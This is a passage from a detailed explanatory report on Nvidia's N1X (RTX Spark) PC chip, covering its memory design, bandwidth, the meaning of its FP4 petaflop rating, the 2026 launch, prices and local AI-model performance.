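TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, makes both dies with a 3-nanometre process. "3-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the size of any particular part. A newer generation generally fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for the same work. Nvidia used an older process for its earlier Blackwell GPUs, so ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) called the GB10 technically the most advanced Blackwell product at the time.

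HotHardware describes the connection between the dies as a silicon bridge, but TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) identifies the GB10's packaging as CoWoS-R. This TSMC method joins dies through thin layers of copper wiring in a polymer instead of through silicon. The N1X probably uses it too.

In its published specifications, Nvidia rates RTX Spark at 45 to 80 watts in laptops and 140 watts in compact desktops. This rating is the thermal design power, roughly the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove during sustained work. The chip can briefly draw more power than its rating.

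The CPU and GPU share this power budget. A separate laptop graphics card can be rated at 140 watts, so 80 watts for both processors is low. Two laptops with the same N1X can differ in speed because each PC maker chooses a rating within the range and designs its own cooling. A laptop at 45 watts has about a third of the desktop's power but should be much more than a third as fast, because chips need disproportionately more power as their clock speed rises.

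### How unified memory works

The N1X has up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and thin laptops. The CPU and GPU share it. This is easiest to understand by following the data in a conventional gaming laptop, where the graphics card has its own memory:

1. The CPU loads the data, for example a 3D scene or an AI model, from the drive into main memory.
2. The graphics driver copies the data over a PCI Express connection into the graphics card's memory.
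3. The GPU reads its copy and does the calculation.
4. If the CPU needs the result, the driver copies it back.

The copying takes time, but the small graphics memory is a bigger problem. Suppose a scene needs 12 gigabytes and the card has 8. The other 4 gigabytes stay in main memory, and the GPU has to fetch them over PCI Express whenever it needs them. With eight lanes of PCI Express 5.0, at about 32 GB/s, reading all 4 gigabytes once takes an eighth of a second, while a game running at 60 frames a second has only a sixtieth of a second for each frame.

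On the N1X, the CPU loads the data into the shared memory once and passes the address to the GPU, which reads the data in place. At 300 GB/s, the GPU can read the same 4 gigabytes in about 13 milliseconds.

Because the CPU and GPU share memory, the GPU can read an outdated value when the CPU changes a number, since the new value may be in the CPU's cache while main memory still contains the old one. Programmers can prevent this by clearing the relevant caches at the right moments, but that is slow and easy to get wrong. The GB10 is coherent, meaning the hardware automatically ensures that the CPU and GPU each read the other's latest changes.

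Laptops with built-in graphics and Apple's Arm-based Macs already share memory, though not with a large Nvidia GPU. The benefit of sharing memory depends partly on software. A program written for a separate graphics card may still copy data from one part of the shared memory to another, which wastes time and space until its developers change it.

The GPU cannot have all the memory, because Windows and other programs need some. Mujtaba reports that users of a 128 GB machine can assign up to 111 GB to the GPU from within Windows. No laptop graphics card has nearly that much. The advantage is much smaller on machines with 24 GB, the lowest amount available, because a conventional laptop with 16 GB of main memory and an 8 GB graphics card has the same total.

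### Memory bandwidth

The price of all this capacity is speed. One can calculate a chip's memory bandwidth by multiplying the number of data wires to the memory by the number of bits each wire carries a second, then dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. The GB10 has 256 wires, and its controller supports up to 9.4 billion bits a second on each:

256 × 9.4 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 301 billion bytes a second, or 301 GB/s

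The DGX Spark's memory runs at about 8.5 billion bits a second per wire, which gives the 273 GB/s in Nvidia's (2025) datasheet. For the N1X, Nvidia gave 300 GB/s in the June keynote but left bandwidth out of its specification table. MediaTek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark* lists "up to 300 GB/s", so individual computers could be slower.

This table compares the N1X with other chips, using their makers' maximum figures:

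| Chip | Most memory | Data wires | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB, shared | 256 | 256 GB/s |
| GB10 in the DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared | 256 | 273 GB/s |
| N1X | 128 GB, shared | 256 | 300 GB/s |
| Apple M5 Pro | 64 GB, shared | 256 | 307 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 for laptops | 8 GB, GPU only | 128 | 384 GB/s |
| Apple M5 Max | 128 GB, shared | 512 | 614 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 for desktops | 12 GB, GPU only | 192 | 672 GB/s |

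The desktop RTX 5070 has fewer wires than the N1X but more than twice the bandwidth, because its GDDR7 memory, which is made for graphics cards, carries 28 billion bits a second on each wire. GDDR7 uses more power and is hard to install in large amounts, so a thin laptop with 128 gigabytes of it would be impractical. Apple got more bandwidth from low-power memory by doubling the number of wires in the M5 Max, but the extra wires require a larger, more expensive chip.

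Graphics cards have another advantage that the table does not show. A card's GPU has all of the card's bandwidth to itself, while the N1X's GPU shares 300 GB/s with the CPU.

The N1X's memory bandwidth is similar to that of AMD's large chip and the M5 Pro, and well below that of the M5 Max. The N1X can hold more data than a laptop graphics card, but it reads the data more slowly. This especially affects language models, because how fast they generate text depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

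### What the "1 petaflop" means

Nvidia advertises up to 1 petaflop of AI performance, or a million billion operations a second. Leveluplogy's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」は何がすごい？* (2026) reported that the head of Nvidia's Japanese business, at a briefing in Tokyo in November 2026, compared this with the work of supercomputers that would once have been too big for the room. Without more explanation, the comparison is misleading, because Nvidia's figure is for 4-bit numbers, in a format called FP4, while IBM's Roadrunner used 64-bit numbers when it became the first supercomputer to reach a petaflop in 2008.

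Four bits have 16 combinations. In FP4 they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. These values alone would be far too crude for an AI model, so Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. Suppose a group has a factor of 0.1 and contains 0.31 and 0.26. Dividing them by the factor gives 3.1 and 2.6. The nearest available value to both is 3, so the chip treats both as 0.3.

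Models can often tolerate such rounding, especially if their developers prepared them for it. Smaller numbers take less memory and need much simpler circuits to multiply, so a chip can process more of them at once. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the GPU performs 31 trillion operations a second, about 3% of a petaflop.

The figure also assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, since their result is always zero. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip them only if half of the numbers in each small group are zero, in a pattern the hardware supports. The cores then finish in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them.

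A footnote in Nvidia's DGX Spark datasheet confirms that the GB10's petaflop is a theoretical figure "using the sparsity feature". Without sparsity, the chip performs 500 trillion operations a second. The same must be true of the N1X, because it has the same number of GPU cores and would need to run them at about 5 gigahertz, roughly twice the speed of current GPUs, to reach a petaflop without sparsity.

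Few downloadable language models have the required pattern of zeros. Developers would have to set half the numbers in the relevant parts of the model to zero, and usually train it again to recover lost accuracy. For most buyers, 500 trillion operations per second is therefore the more useful maximum, and it applies only to models in FP4. Tensor cores generally lose half their speed when the numbers double in length, so the maximum falls to about 250 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 125 trillion at best with 16-bit ones. A laptop with a low power rating may not sustain even these speeds.

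### The versions on sale

Nvidia made N1X the official name of the chip in September 2026, when it announced two versions. These are the current specifications:

| | Full version, laptop | Smaller version, laptop | Full version, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Maximum memory | 128 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Power rating | 45–80 W | 45–80 W | 140 W |

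In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* listed 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory for the 18-core version. By November, Nvidia's table gave a limit of 64 gigabytes. There is still no third version of the chip.

The smaller version has a sixth fewer CUDA cores. HotHardware heard before the launch that it would have nine CPU cores of each type. It is probably the same chip with some parts switched off, since chipmakers often sell chips with minor defects this way, but Nvidia has not said so. At the same clock speed as the larger version, its GPU would reach about 830 trillion FP4 operations a second with sparsity and 415 trillion without.

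### How does the N1X differ from the GB10?

In June, ServeTheHome could not tell whether the N1X was a distinct chip or a GB10 with a new name. Android Authority treats them as the same chip. HotHardware calls them fundamentally similar, with different configurations and tuning for low-power devices. In *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, an October 2026 review for the German site ComputerBase, Timm also traces the N1X's architecture to the GB10 of 2025.

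The clearest differences are in the computers around the chip. RTX Spark machines run Windows, while the DGX Spark runs Nvidia's version of Linux. The DGX Spark also has a ConnectX-7 network adapter, which can connect two of the machines to run a larger AI model. The adapter is a separate chip, so its absence from a laptop does not mean that the N1X itself is different. The laptops have lower power limits and come in more memory sizes. Nvidia has not described any changes to the silicon itself.

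### Is there an NPU?

Engadget reported in June that RTX Spark has an NPU fast enough for Microsoft's Copilot+ label. Nvidia's specification table does not list one, MediaTek does not mention one among its contributions, and the Hot Chips diagram of the GB10 does not show one. Such diagrams are simplified, so the CPU die could contain an NPU that neither company advertises. There is not enough evidence to tell whether it does.

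An NPU would add little speed, because the GPU can do more than ten times the 40 trillion operations a second that Copilot+ requires. It could still save energy by running small, hours-long tasks, such as blurring the background of a video call, at low power while the GPU idles.

### What is known about the N1?

The smaller chip on Nvidia's roadmap for this generation is rated at 400 trillion FP4 operations a second, according to ServeTheHome. HotHardware's article calls it a "400 petaflop" chip, which is a thousand times too high. Nvidia's specification table did not yet list the N1 in November.

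Everything else about it comes from rumours. HotHardware heard of one version with 12 CPU cores and 2,560 CUDA cores, and another with 10 CPU cores and 2,048 CUDA cores. Both would have a power rating of around 45 watts and up to 64 gigabytes of memory. The larger version fits the roadmap well, because 2,560 is about 42% of 6,144, and 42% of a petaflop is close to 400 trillion operations.

The N1 would also have only 128 wires to its memory, half as many as the N1X. At the same speed per wire, that would give it about 150 GB/s of memory bandwidth, almost the same as Apple's basic M5.

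## When did the computers arrive, and what do they cost?

Nvidia set no public date for its PC chip until 1 June 2026, when it unveiled the N1X and promised computers for the fall. Laptops arrived on 16 October and compact desktops on 18 November. The cheapest model costs $2,599, which is 73% above the top of the $1,000 to $1,500 range that Jason Tsai of Digitimes had recommended.

### From the unveiling to the shops

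In June, Nvidia said that laptops and compact desktops would come from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, with models from Acer and Gigabyte to follow. The laptops would have 14- to 16-inch screens. The thinnest would be 14 millimetres thick, and the lightest would weigh three pounds (about 1.4 kilograms). The announcement did not include prices.

At least one of the laptops, Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, was still some way from finished in late July, when a tester got hold of a prototype and Microsoft had about eleven weeks left to finish it. Ferreira (2026), in *Mystery reviewer 'finds' Nvidia RTX Spark prototype laptop*, thought the prototype had potential but needed to be "in the oven a good while longer".

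At the IFA electronics trade show in Berlin in early September, Nvidia narrowed the release date to October. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* reported that the exact day would vary by PC maker, and that Lenovo's Yoga 9n and a small Acer desktop had joined the lineup. Nvidia also announced the 20-core and 18-core versions but still gave no prices, as TechRadar's *Nvidia's game-changing RTX Spark laptops are coming in October* noted. Windows Central expected the 18-core version to allow laptops priced "closer to $2,000".

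Buyers learned the price and shipping date on 7 October, when Microsoft held a Surface event and several brands opened pre-orders. *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) gave a starting price of $2,599 and a shipping date of Friday, 16 October. Sales began that day, according to CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売。AI処理とゲーム性能を両立した新プラットフォーム* (2026), a report on a Japanese technology site. That report and Gibson's *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (2026), on a South African trade site, both name the six makers from the June announcement.

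The first desktops followed a month later. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, announced that models from Asus, Dell and MSI were available from 18 November. They have 10-gigabit Ethernet, a fast wired network connection, for moving large files to and from shared storage. Desktops from Acer, Gigabyte and HP were still to come, along with Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, but Walker gave no dates for them.

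Other countries got the computers at different times. In Japan, Lenovo set a 27 November release date for the Yoga 9n 2-in-1, a laptop that converts into a tablet, according to ケータイ Watch's *レノボ、RTX Spark搭載のノートパソコン「Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 Gen 11」27日発売 約91万円* (2026). In Malaysia, the dealer emarque was offering six laptops and two desktops by late November. According to its shop page, *RTX Spark Laptops*, the Surface and the Asus and MSI laptops were in stock, the dealer had to order the Lenovo models from the manufacturer, and MSI's desktop was available only for pre-order. HP had not yet set Malaysian prices.

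### Why did it take until October 2026?

Rumours had put the launch in 2025, then in the first half of 2026. Ganti (2026), in *Nvidia N1X tipped to debut this year alongside Dell and Lenovo laptops*, also mentioned an earlier report that the first laptops could arrive as late as the second quarter. The N1X was never late relative to Nvidia's own announcements. The wait after 2025 still needs explaining, because a very similar chip was already on sale by then.

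One rumoured cause of the wait is a fault in the chip, which Nvidia has not confirmed. A serious fault in the basic design is unlikely to explain the whole wait, because Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, whose GB10 chip shares that design, in October 2025, a full year before the laptops. Nvidia had planned to release the DGX Spark in May 2025, so the engineers may have had to fix something in the shared design before October. A fault that mattered only in a laptop, for example in how the chip saves power when idle, could have taken longer to fix.

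Other reports in 2025 blamed Microsoft's timetable for Windows. This explanation is also unconfirmed, but it fits the order of events better. The DGX Spark runs Linux, so Nvidia could sell it without waiting for Microsoft. A Windows laptop needs an operating system and drivers that work reliably with the new chip, including when the laptop sleeps and wakes. In June 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft were also still adding security functions to Windows for AI agents, though nothing shows that this work delayed the launch.

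The third possible reason for the timing is application software. In June, Nvidia said that Adobe's updated programs should start to arrive alongside the computers. Some came later. In the November post, Walker announced Arm versions of Illustrator and InDesign, while the Arm version of Substance 3D Painter, a program for colouring 3D models, was still a public test version. Nvidia did not wait for every important program to be ready, though it may have waited for some.

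Windows and its drivers are the most plausible main cause, but this is an inference from the DGX Spark's earlier release. The leaks deserve some caution because they were wrong about other things. Ganti, who repeated the story about "bugs and software issues", also expected the first machines to include an Alienware gaming laptop from Dell and a Legion gaming laptop from Lenovo, and mentioned a second chip called N1V. Dell instead launched an XPS and Lenovo launched two Yogas, all aimed mainly at people who edit video, design or write software. Nvidia has not announced an N1V.

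### The computers and their prices

The cheapest laptop with Nvidia's N1X chip costs $2,599, according to Chiappetta (2026), *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*. The review puts "Starting @ $2599" directly after the chip's name, but the price is for a complete laptop, and Nvidia does not sell the N1X to the public. Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live* gives the same starting price for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra and also lists prices for two better versions. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* found the same price for the Surface at Amazon and Asus's ProArt P14 at Best Buy.

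Dell's XPS 16 Creator Edition costs much more. Hunt (2026), in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*, listed pre-orders ranging from the $2,599 Surface to the Dell at $3,799. These are the US prices, before sales tax:

| Laptop | Version | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 24 GB memory, 512 GB storage | $2,599 |
| Asus ProArt P14 | 18-core | $2,600 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 18-core, 32 GB memory, 1 TB storage | $2,829–$3,000 |
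| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 32 GB memory, 1 TB storage | $3,700 |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | Price at pre-order | $3,799 |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 128 GB memory, 1 TB storage | $5,900 |

Lenovo sells the Yoga Pro 9n in the United States as the Pro 9n. Its price range comes from four retailers listed in Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Pro 9n review* on 22 November, shortly before Black Friday, so some prices may include discounts. The review counts the Lenovo's lower weight as an advantage over the Surface, and its price as a drawback.

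HP has two laptops, the 14-inch OmniBook X and the 16-inch OmniBook Ultra. The other large models are Asus's ProArt P16 and MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+, which converts into a tablet. Emarque's shop is useful for comparing the range because one dealer sells most of it in one currency:

| Computer | Lowest price in Malaysia | Compared with the Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | RM12,499 | – |
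| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | RM13,999 | +12% |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | RM13,999 | +12% |
| Asus ProArt P14 | RM18,999 | +52% |
| Asus ProArt P16 | RM18,999 | +52% |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | RM19,699 | +58% |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ (desktop) | RM20,999 | +68% |
| Asus ProArt GR1X (desktop) | RM24,699 | +98% |

The ProArt P14 costs the same as the Surface in the United States but 50% more in Malaysia. The most likely reason is that the Malaysian dealer's cheapest P14 has a better chip or more memory. Emarque warns against converting American prices, because duty, warranty and local support also affect what buyers pay.

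The desktops cost the most, even though they have no screen, keyboard or battery. They come only with the 20-core chip, and manufacturers have little reason to offer a version with 24 GB of memory, since people who want a small desktop for AI models are likely to want more.

Prices in Germany and Japan are also high. Notebookinfo's *Lenovo Yoga Pro 9 15N1X11 83SRCTO1WWDE2 Tests & Daten* lists the 20-core Lenovo with 1 TB of storage from €4,749, or about €3,990 without Germany's 19% sales tax. In Japan, the electronics-store version of the Yoga 9n 2-in-1 costs ¥912,780, or about $6,100 at 150 yen to the dollar. In Malaysia, the Yoga 9n starts only 12% above the cheapest Surface, so the Japanese version is probably much better equipped.

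### What the memory adds

GamesRadar+ blames the memory shortage for the high prices. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the memory that computers use while they run. The boom in AI data centres led them to shift production toward memory for servers and high-bandwidth memory for GPUs. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory needs roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making it leaves less memory for laptops and phones. In December 2025 Micron decided to stop selling memory directly to consumers. Nvidia is the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory, so its main business has made its own PCs more expensive.

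PC makers mostly buy memory under contracts whose prices they renegotiate every quarter. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter. Memory that cost a PC maker $100 at the end of 2025 would cost about $190 three months later.

Microsoft's prices make it possible to work out what this means for a buyer. The two 20-core versions of the Surface in the table have the same storage and differ only in memory. The version with 128 GB has 96 GB more and costs $2,200 more:

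$2,200 ÷ 96 GB ≈ $23 per gigabyte

Applying that rate to the different amounts of memory gives these results:

| Memory | Estimated cost to the buyer | Price of the Surface | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | $550 | $2,599 | 21% |
| 32 GB | $730 | $3,700 | 20% |
| 64 GB | $1,470 | about $4,430 (estimate) | 33% |
| 128 GB | $2,930 | $5,900 | 50% |

These shop prices include Microsoft's profit on the memory. Computer makers often take a larger profit on upgrades than on the basic model, so the first 24 or 32 GB may account for less of the price than the table suggests.

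Memory therefore accounts for about half the price of the most expensive Surface, but only about a fifth of the price of the cheapest. If memory prices halved and Microsoft passed on the whole saving, the 128 GB version would fall by almost $1,500 to about $4,430, and the basic version by $275 to about $2,320. Even with free memory, the basic version would cost around $2,050, well above Tsai's limit.

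The shortage most affects the large-memory versions, which make the best use of the chip. Buyers cannot add cheaper memory later, because manufacturers normally solder LPDDR5X to the circuit board. Anyone who might want to run a large AI model in two years has to pay for the memory now.

### What else makes them expensive?

The N1X must account for a good part of the remaining $2,050, because its two dies and their packaging are expensive to make and both Nvidia and MediaTek need to profit from it. Nvidia does not publish what PC makers pay. If they pay $500 a chip, the figure used in the earlier revenue estimates, that leaves about $1,550 for the screen, case, battery, storage and assembly, and for Microsoft's and the retailer's profits. The actual price could be that or considerably higher.

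Retail prices give some idea of the price difference between the 18-core and 20-core chips. The Lenovo with the 18-core chip costs $700 to $870 less than the $3,700 Surface with the 20-core chip, which has the same amounts of memory and storage. The laptops differ in other ways, so the chip doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, the gap is large for two more CPU cores and a fifth more GPU cores. If both versions use the same silicon and cost about the same to make, it mainly reflects what Nvidia and the PC makers think demanding customers will pay.

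The manufacturers also chose to build luxury machines. In June, Nvidia promised aluminium cases and high-quality OLED screens, and the Surface has a mini-LED display, which is also expensive. Nobody has put the 18-core chip in a plain plastic laptop with an ordinary screen. Such a laptop would cost less, but probably still more than $1,500. GamesRadar+ noted that $2,600 is about the price of a gaming laptop with a faster class of Nvidia graphics card, so the buyer is paying partly for a thinner and lighter computer. Tom's Hardware wrote that RTX Spark needed Windows features of its own to justify the Lenovo's price.

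### Is a cheaper version coming?

By late November, Nvidia had not announced a computer with the smaller N1 chip, or a price or release date for one. For now, the cheaper option is a computer with the 18-core N1X, which costs $600 more than Windows Central's September estimate of about $2,000.

An N1 laptop would have a better chance of reaching Tsai's price range. At Microsoft's rate, 16 GB of memory would cost the buyer about $370, leaving about $1,130 of a $1,500 budget for everything else. That is enough for a decent ordinary laptop if the chip is cheap. But Windows, programs and the GPU would share the 16 GB, leaving little room for AI models, so Nvidia would have to sell the laptop mainly on its graphics and battery life.

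## What can this AI computer run by itself?

PC makers use the term "AI computer" for very different machines. Microsoft's version is the Copilot+ PC, which needs 16 GB of memory and an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. Phi Silica, the language model Microsoft made for these NPUs, has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

According to Walker, Nvidia promises that RTX Spark desktops can run language models with 120 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as Phi Silica. Nvidia has also advertised a context of up to a million tokens, which would let the model process roughly 760,000 words at once.

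### How much memory does a model need?

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in memory. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits that each one takes up, divided by eight:

120 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 GB

The usual example is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It needs about 60 GB according to Tom's Hardware, while *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*, a comparison on a personal blog, lists its size as 65 GB and its exact parameter count as 117 billion. Both sizes are probably for the same file, because 65 billion bytes is about 60 GB in the slightly larger gigabytes that computers often use. The file is bigger than the simple sum because it includes scale factors and OpenAI left some parts of the model at 16 bits.

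GPT-OSS-120B would take up about 234 GB if stored entirely in 16-bit numbers, far more memory than any RTX Spark computer has. The promise of 120 billion parameters therefore depends on four-bit numbers. OpenAI trained the model to work in that format, so Nvidia can say that a machine with 128 GB runs it "at full precision". Other models may lose some accuracy when compressed this far.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
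|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 27 GB | 54 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 15 GB | 30 GB | 60 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 70 GB | 140 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 59 GB | 117 GB | 234 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 671 GB | 1,342 GB |

If Windows and other programs take 8 GB, this is roughly what fits on each machine:

- **32 GB:** a model of about 30 billion parameters at four bits, with room for a moderately long text.
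- **64 GB:** a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits, or a 30-billion-parameter model at eight.
- **128 GB:** GPT-OSS-120B, or a 70-billion-parameter model at eight bits.

GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia's headline model, is slightly too large for the 64 GB machines. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) notes that the hardware site StorageReview tested Dell's GB10 desktop with 64 GB and 128 GB of memory and found them equally fast until the 64 GB version ran out of its 58.8 GB of usable memory. Anyone who buys an RTX Spark computer to run GPT-OSS-120B has to buy the most expensive version.

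### The million-token context

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The software stores these lists in a cache so that the GPU does not have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each stores eight sets of keys and eight sets of values per token, with 128 numbers in a set and two bytes per number:

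80 layers × 2 × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes per token

A context of 10,000 tokens would then take up 3.3 GB, and a million tokens 328 GB, more than nine times as much as the four-bit model.

GPT-OSS-120B needs much less memory. It has 36 layers, but half of them look back only 128 tokens, and its sets of keys and values are half as long. Its cache grows by about 37,000 bytes per token, so a million tokens would add 37 GB to the 65 GB model, for a total of 102 GB. That would fit in the 111 GB that a 128 GB machine can assign to the GPU, but OpenAI designed the model for only about 131,000 tokens.

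Nvidia's claim is therefore possible on a 128 GB machine, but only with a model designed for such long texts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family is one example, because most layers in these models keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache.

### How fast can it write?

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPU must read every parameter the model uses from memory, which takes much longer than the multiplications. The highest possible speed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes read per token.

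Llama 3.1 70B is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. At four bits, that is 35 GB:

300 GB/s ÷ 35 GB ≈ 8.6 tokens a second

GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its developers divided most of the parameters into groups called experts, and a small part of the model chooses a few experts for each token. It uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time, or about 2.55 GB at four bits:

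300 GB/s ÷ 2.55 GB ≈ 118 tokens a second

The larger model can be almost 14 times as fast. All its experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. This kind of model suits the N1X's large but fairly slow memory.

Real speeds are lower, partly because the GPU also has to read the cache and spends some time waiting. Nvidia published test results for the DGX Spark, whose GB10 reads 273 GB/s. In each test the machine handled a single request with a prompt of 2,048 tokens and an answer of 128. The calculated limits are simplified, because they count every parameter at exactly four bits:

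| Model | Read per token | Calculated limit | Measured, tokens a second | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 7 GB | 39 | 22.7 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 GB | 68 | 38.7 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.55 GB | 107 | 55.4 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 GB | 152 | 82.7 | 54% |

If the N1X also reaches 52 to 58% of its limit, it would generate 61 to 68 tokens a second with GPT-OSS-120B and about 5 with the dense 70-billion-parameter model. Five tokens a second is close to reading speed, but many recent models generate long reasoning before they answer, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take ten minutes at that rate.

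The software also makes a large difference. In October 2025, LMSYS (2025) measured 49.7 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-20B on the DGX Spark using Ollama, a popular program. Nvidia's figure of 82.7 is for the same model and machine using llama.cpp, the open-source software on which Ollama was originally built. At the June unveiling, Nvidia advertised a further doubling of llama.cpp's speed, so test results for these computers can go out of date within months.

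### Why does reading a prompt depend on computing power?

When a model processes a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can read a set of parameters from memory once and use it for hundreds or thousands of tokens at the same time. The speed of this step is therefore limited by how quickly the GPU can multiply.

Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 billion. In Nvidia's test, the DGX Spark read the prompt at 10,257 tokens a second:

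10,257 tokens × 16 billion operations ≈ 164 trillion operations a second

That is about a third of the chip's maximum of 500 trillion operations a second for four-bit numbers. When the same model was writing, the GPU performed only about 0.6 trillion. Nvidia's petaflop figure therefore matters for reading prompts but hardly at all for writing answers to one person.

Tom's Hardware found the same pattern when it compared the DGX Spark with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, whose memory bandwidth is similar. The DGX Spark was much faster at reading prompts, especially long ones, because it has more computing power. This helps agents, which often have to read long files before writing a short reply.

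Even so, reading a million tokens would take a long time. The DGX Spark read the short test prompt at 1,725 tokens a second with GPT-OSS-120B. At that speed, a million tokens would take almost ten minutes, and the real time would probably be much longer, because the computation for each token grows with the amount of text before it.

### What did tests of the finished computers find?

In November 2026, StorageReview tested Qwen3.8-27B on four small desktops. The model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and is dense. StorageReview used a compressed format called Q4_K_M, which averages a little under five bits per parameter, so the GPU has to read about 16 GB for each token. Voltgrid News collected these results, in tokens a second:

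| Computer | Chip running the model | Bandwidth | One request | Eight requests, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 | 608 GB/s | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Asus ProArt GR1X | N1X | 300 GB/s | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | N1X | 300 GB/s | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | GB10 | 273 GB/s | 11.0 | 35.3 |

For one user, the machines rank in speed by their memory bandwidth. The calculated limit for the N1X is about 19 tokens a second, and the two RTX Spark machines reached roughly 70% of that limit. The Corsair has twice the bandwidth because its GPU is a separate workstation card with its own memory.

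When the GPU handles eight requests at once, it can use each parameter it reads for all eight answers. Computing power then matters more, and the RTX Spark machines move into first place. Their total output triples, although each user gets only about five tokens a second.

The comparison between the N1X and the GB10 is not fully reliable. The N1X machines ran Windows, while the Dell with the GB10 ran Linux. StorageReview gave the Dell prompts of 8,192 tokens and asked for answers of 1,024 tokens, but did not publish the lengths for the Windows tests. The N1X machines were 19% faster with one request but have only 10% more bandwidth. Shorter prompts in the Windows tests could explain the rest of the difference.

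Reviewers praised the laptops' AI performance. Chiappetta found it "class-leading", and Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* was similarly positive, though less so about games. Killian (2026), in *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, praised "outstanding local AI performance" but found the price hard to justify for other uses. However, Tom's Hardware tested the top version of the Surface, and Killian's HP cost $6,229, almost twice as much as the basic model, so their praise may not apply to a $2,599 laptop with 24 GB of memory.

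A large shared memory helps most clearly when a model doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory. The blog comparison ran GPT-OSS-120B in Ollama on a DGX Spark and on a PC with an RTX 4080, a fast graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The DGX Spark generated 41 tokens a second and the PC generated 12, because the PC's CPU had to do 78% of the work. The graphics card would be faster with a model that fits in its 16 GB.

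In *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*, Łysoń (2026) warns against judging these machines by speed alone. A computer that writes 15 tokens a second may have room for a larger model than one that writes 40, and the larger model may solve a problem the smaller one gets wrong. Łysoń therefore wrote a benchmark that also checks whether programs run and answers are correct. In the Polish title, Łysoń calls the Asus desktop a computer of the future that almost nobody needs today.

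The N1X also has strong competition on memory. Apple's M5 Max can generate at most about 17.5 tokens a second with the dense 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 8.6 for the N1X, because its memory bandwidth is higher. AMD's newer machines already offer 192 GB of memory, according to *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026). Nvidia's main advantage over both is CUDA, which many AI researchers and developers already use.

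### Images, video and fine-tuning

Most image generators start with random noise and improve the whole picture over a series of steps. Each step requires a lot of calculation with the same parameters, so computing power matters more for generating images than for writing text.

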